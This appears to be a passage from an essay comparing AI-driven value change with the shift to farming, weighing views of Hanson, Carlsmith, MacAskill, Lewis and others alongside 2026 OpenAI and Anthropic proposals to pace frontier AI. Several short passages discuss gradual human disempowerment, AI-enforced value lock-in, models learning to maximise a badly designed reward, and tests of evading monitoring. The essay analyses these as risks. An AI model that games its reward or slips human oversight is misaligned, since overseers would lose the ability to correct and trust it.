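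A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* replied that random changes to a car engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but a competent engineer can improve it. So Yudkowsky and Soares can object to unguided change without objecting to all change. This is a good answer, but if Garfinkel is right that nobody chose the move to farming, the history that produced us was mostly unguided, and most of us are glad of the result.

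### Would prevention have been a mistake?

Hanson's argument persuades people because they assume it would have been terrible if their ancestors had stopped history. It would have been terrible by our values, but those ancestors had no reason to bring about just any people who would be pleased to exist.

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied by granting, for the sake of argument, that human values would drift even without AI until the future held nothing we care about. He wrote that if we want the future to be good, we then need more control over human drift as well. Even creatures who loved suffering would be glad that nobody had given them other values, so Carlsmith set aside our own approval and asked whether the ancient Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they had not made us more Greek.

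One traditional answer is that past people would have accepted later values on reflection. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery was wrong, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own values. But Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. He seems to think both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection and that we should follow their example and leave the future alone. Carlsmith pointed out that this would probably lead to a future that would horrify us too.

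Carlsmith is right that, as a matter of rational choice, the more freely values drift, the more a society that cares about the future stands to gain by steering. Hanson can still argue that steering would fail or sacrifice too much, as he did in his conversation with Katja Grace. He said that once colonists leave for other stars, nobody on Earth can control what they become, so a civilization that wants to keep its values must stay in the solar system. He expects such a civilization to decay slowly, and he would rather have strange descendants who fill a million galaxies. People who care less than he does about the size of the future may reasonably choose differently.

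Carlsmith wanted to leave room for changes to our present opinions that we would endorse on reflection, and he admitted that controlling the values of future people made him uneasy.

Hanson has also become less relaxed about change. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes him as a lifelong optimist whose writing turned darker a few years ago, and quotes him saying that he can no longer stay loyal to his own culture. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says old people discover that even the world's seemingly deepest values have changed. He objects mainly to changes that make a culture less able to survive. So he too wants to steer change, but by a different standard from Carlsmith's.

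### Does biology keep human values within bounds?

According to Lantz, Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a civilization that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC. Mowshowitz doesn't share those values, but he thought he would be mostly fine with the values of most past civilizations, and he credited this to the way biological humans work. Grace also suspected that biology keeps people within limits that an AI could cross. Garfinkel agreed that human biology creates at least very strong biases toward certain values and that AI systems need not have those biases.

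History supports the first half of this reply but offers almost no evidence about the second. Foragers, farmers and factory workers had nearly the same brains, and despite everything that changed, they all loved their children and cared about some form of fairness. The record therefore shows how far values move while biology stays the same, and we can't infer from it how far they would move without that constraint.

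Hanson answered that culture makes people's desires nearly as easy to change as an AI's. He also expects early AIs to resemble us, because companies will build them to fill human roles and customers will want them to act as if they shared human values. Children acquire many of their values under similar pressure. He expects AIs to sincerely carry on debates such as the one between Plato and Aristotle. His best point is that our descendants may alter their own biology. He said that even digital copies of human minds could evolve into something very strange. If so, Mowshowitz's comfort with the past is a good guide only to a future in which people don't alter their brains.

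Whether early resemblance would last depends partly on how predictable the effects of training are. In a discussion of Hanson's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Falk Lieder argued that the taste for ice cream was predictable. Animals need to detect useful food, but any detector checks only a few features, so it will respond to a new food with the same features even if that food isn't useful. If engineers can foresee such errors in AI, they may be able to prevent them. Erich Grunewald replied that this argument works for ice cream but not for peacocks' tails, and that nobody could have deduced poetry, chess or monasticism from natural selection.

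The record of farming supports a view between these two positions. Barry, Child and Bacon correctly predicted that people who store food would press their children harder to be obedient. But nobody could have predicted from the spread of barley farming that Egyptians would think their king was a god. People who steer a large change can perhaps foresee its general direction, but the particular beliefs that come with it will probably surprise them.

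Another participant in the discussion quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI to dogs. Most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which ones have puppies. People likewise still decide which AIs to develop and release, whereas no one had that kind of control over early farming societies. The comparison would be much less reassuring if AIs came to design their successors without human oversight.

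### Extinction and lost influence

Many people who fear AI are afraid that it will kill them, and the argument that their values would have changed anyway does not address that fear.

The closest precedent is Denmark, where foragers had reason to resist the farmers who replaced them, whatever they thought of village life. In his conversation with Hanson, Aaronson drew a related distinction between wanting your group to dominate everyone else and wanting it only to go on existing. Moral philosophers find the second wish much easier to defend.

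Hanson replied that people who worry about being wiped out should care more about law than about shared values. He said that a person moving to a foreign country asks whether it has stable courts and respects property. Aaronson answered that a Jewish family thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have been wise to look at more than the laws then in force. Events in the Andaman Islands partly support both views. Indian law protects the Sentinelese, who share few values with the people who enforce it, but no law saved the Great Andamanese.

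Between extinction and ordinary value change lies the possibility that people survive but matter less. Garfinkel thinks that AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by foragers' values, but he treats this as a separate question from whether we will have less freedom to choose the outcome. He divides the fear of "losing control of our future" into three clearer ones:

- Even the most powerful people may have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings.
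- Future people may be unusually dissatisfied with their world.
- Humanity may miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future.

The people in the film *The Matrix*, who live in a machine-run simulation, may have only slightly less control over the distant future than foragers had 20,000 years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. Garfinkel adds that all three outcomes could happen even if AIs did roughly what their users intended. The third could come about through politics alone. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology, failed for reasons that had little to do with the bomb's design.

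*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how the first of these outcomes could come about without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AIs do the work and their output funds the state, rulers lose much of their reason to serve people. Replacing people with AIs may still make sense to each employer or official who does it, just as each family in the valley gained by fencing its own field.

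Morris's explanation of industrial values makes this worry more serious. If political equality spread because it made industrial societies more productive, it could fade once an economy no longer needs most people's work. If Hanson is right that people became more egalitarian because they became rich, a rich society might stay egalitarian even if it needed few workers. The two explanations fit the past about equally well but imply different futures, so it would be unwise to rely on the more reassuring one.

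Some people who reject a handover to AI may still end up with one. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz was glad that so many people say they don't want to give AI the future. But he thought strong forces would push toward a handover, and that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse in one way or another. He concluded that without a good plan for even a well-behaved superintelligence, it would be close to insane to keep trying to build one.

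### The argument against lock-in

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord worry about the opposite danger, that a society will fix its values permanently. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill points out that Romans could think themselves civilized and still watch prisoners die in the Colosseum. If they had been able to fix their values, people might still be watching such deaths. He argues that we should not fix ours either, because almost every past generation held some values that we find abominable, and we are unlikely to be the first exception. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord counts a permanent bad order as an existential catastrophe even if its members want it, for instance if they never recognize some serious injustice. Both favor a long period of reflection before humanity commits itself to anything irreversible.

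The claim that locking in Roman values would have been a disaster relies on present values. A Roman who loved the games, and would still have loved them after any amount of thought, had no reason to agree. MacAskill's argument shows that lock-in would have been bad by the Romans' own values only if many of them would have condemned such cruelty on reflection, so that lock-in would have kept them from discovering what their values implied. It is plausible that many Romans would have rejected slavery on reflection, but much less plausible that they would have rejected ancestor worship.

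The conclusion also depends on using Romans as the example. Suppose foragers had fixed their values 10,000 years ago and somehow made everyone keep them. Hardly anyone would have lived under a king or been born a slave. But almost half of all children would still die before they grew up, few women would have equal standing with men, and feuds would still kill people. This is a mixed result by present values, but it might have been a success by the foragers' own. So the claim that locking in past values would always have been a disaster fits slaveholding empires better than mobile bands.

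MacAskill's case for leaving values open also depends on what would change them. Suppose we think there is a 40 percent chance our values contain a serious error, and we score a future with sound values at 100 and one with a serious error at 20. If we lock in our values now, the expected score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20, or 68. Suppose instead that we leave them open, and later generations have an even chance of correcting an error and a chance d of corrupting sound values. The expected score is then 84 − 48d, which exceeds 68 only if d is below one third.

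Someone who thinks argument and experience drive moral change will set d low and side with MacAskill. If they instead agree with Hanson that people mostly adopt whatever values suit their circumstances, they should set d much higher, and leaving values open is then no safer than locking them in. In either case, the best policy would lower d without preventing corrections, for example by protecting free argument and keeping power spread out. MacAskill accepts that this may require locking in a few institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in, which he calls the lock-in paradox.

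No forager or emperor could lock anything in for long, because the people guarding it die and their successors change their minds. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could remove this obstacle. A regime could have its constitution enforced by AIs that do not age and could compare themselves with stored copies to detect any change. If he is right, it is not very reassuring that Japan's isolation ended after about 215 years and Habsburg resistance to railways after about 55, because an AI-enforced order might never end.

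Lock-in might also happen without a regime that wants it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to millions of users, and then learn from what those users write. Qiu and colleagues found lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote after new versions of GPT came out. This is suggestive, but the mix of users and tasks may have changed too, and narrower conversations with a chatbot do not show that people's values have narrowed.

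### One generation's power over the next

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Each generation limits what its successors can do and resists the generation before it. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, every later generation would be weaker, however wonderful the machines it inherited. Lewis expected a few planners, rather than the whole generation, to hold this power.

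Lewis did not object to parents passing on their values. He compared traditional teaching to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Traditional teachers held themselves to the standard they taught, whereas the planners would be bound by no standard and would choose one for other people. A band that taught its children to share by sharing was teaching in the traditional way, as are the Amish, who live by their own rules and let each young adult decide whether to join.

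Under Lewis's distinction, foragers may teach but not manipulate. The distinction is harder to apply to AI, because somebody has to train the system, and if a developer declines to choose its values, the training data will determine them. Carlsmith imagined a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone who diverts it toward a button that creates Bill, who cares about duty, has not brainwashed Sally, since she never existed. But he thought that training present AI systems raises a more serious worry about brainwashing, because training doesn't create a mind from nothing. Lewis's fear that a few planners would hold the power also applies directly to the handful of companies developing AI.

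Hanson appeals to fairness instead. According to Lantz, when Grace asked whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants forget what we care about, Hanson answered that this seemed neither feasible nor fair. Our ancestors took the same risk with us, and we chose what to become, so our descendants should be free to choose too. Parents raise children to be like them but let them decide some things for themselves, and a grandfather may not mind if his heirs ignore his instructions for the property he left them.

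The last point is weak because, by Hanson's account, our ancestors did not know what was coming and so never decided to take that risk. We owe them no generosity in return for a benefit they did not intend. The comparison with children is better, but a father who lets his daughter choose her own career doesn't usually feel bound to let a stranger take her place. Hanson counts AIs as descendants because they could inherit our ideas and institutions, if not our genes. Mowshowitz does not, and said he would be confused and upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AIs to.

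Hanson suggested judging loyalties by whether they help one's genes or ideas last. In his view, loyalty to one's family or region does, but loyalty to one's own generation, to humans who stay on Earth, or to biological minds does not. Aaronson answered that only moral reasoning can settle which loyalties we ought to have. By the own-values test, Aaronson is right, because a woman who loves her children for their own sake has no reason to love a machine equally just because it will spread her opinions more widely.

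Fairness still matters, because anyone who wants later people to run their own lives has a reason not to decide everything for them. But descendants can't make choices if they have died out or live under an order they can't change. So fairness supports preventing extinction and lock-in, and is mainly an objection to planners who also want to settle everything else. When Mowshowitz asked how badly things would have to go before Hanson wished that nobody had built AI, Hanson said the outcome would have to be worse than humanity living for some number of years and then dying out. He found it very hard to say which futures were that bad.

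### OpenAI, Anthropic and a limit on capability

In late 2026 two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly discussed how to slow their own work. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's test data the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Companies could agree not to go below a given level until they can monitor their models well enough.

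OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, even if the system is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI also reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

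Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw drawbacks in using this one as a limit. It describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn such things as writing code and solving science problems. The Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives some of his comparisons:

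| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize the reward instead of doing what its makers want. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies.

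Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of an AI disaster depends heavily on what developers and societies choose to do, rather than being fixed. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he suggests that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

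### What carries over from the past

These companies face a version of the game between the two bands in the valley. Each may prefer that everyone go slowly, but loses ground if it slows down alone. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states resembles the fear of invasion that led Russia to build railways after the Crimean War. The main difference is that a few companies and governments could now agree on a great deal, whereas foragers would have needed agreement among bands that lived on different continents and did not know of one another.

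Agreement also requires that each party can see what the others do. The fishers of Alanya could watch one another's boats. OpenAI complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Outside auditors or a shared measure could help, but the measure has to capture what matters. Foragers would have had similar trouble saying what to forbid. In Jordan, people tended barley that still looked wild, so a ban on domesticated barley would have come too late. A ban on models with low perplexity could likewise miss a model that became powerful through later training.

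The people deciding now have much better foresight than the first farmers did, though they disagree about nearly every detail. But they have less time. Farming villages often stayed fairly equal for a thousand years, which gave forty generations a chance to notice trouble. Hanson doubts that clock time matters and would instead count the events that the creatures involved live through. That may be right for AIs that think quickly, but the people who have to supervise them still work at human speed and take years to change a law.

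This makes delay more valuable than it would have been for most foragers, who could have waited ten generations without learning what growing barley would lead to. Common Dreams quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks of merely waiting would hardly matter, but the delay could matter a great deal if researchers use it to find a fault that they could not correct later.

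The past is least useful for estimating what people would gain or lose, because large changes have turned out both well and badly by the earlier society's values. Early farming made most people's work harder, while industry eventually saved nearly half of all children from an early death. But the odds of steering a large change have improved. A forager band had almost no chance of keeping the whole world from farming. A government that can inspect the few companies able to train the most powerful models has a much better chance of steering AI, so it can justify larger sacrifices, provided it protects something people would still care about after thinking it through.
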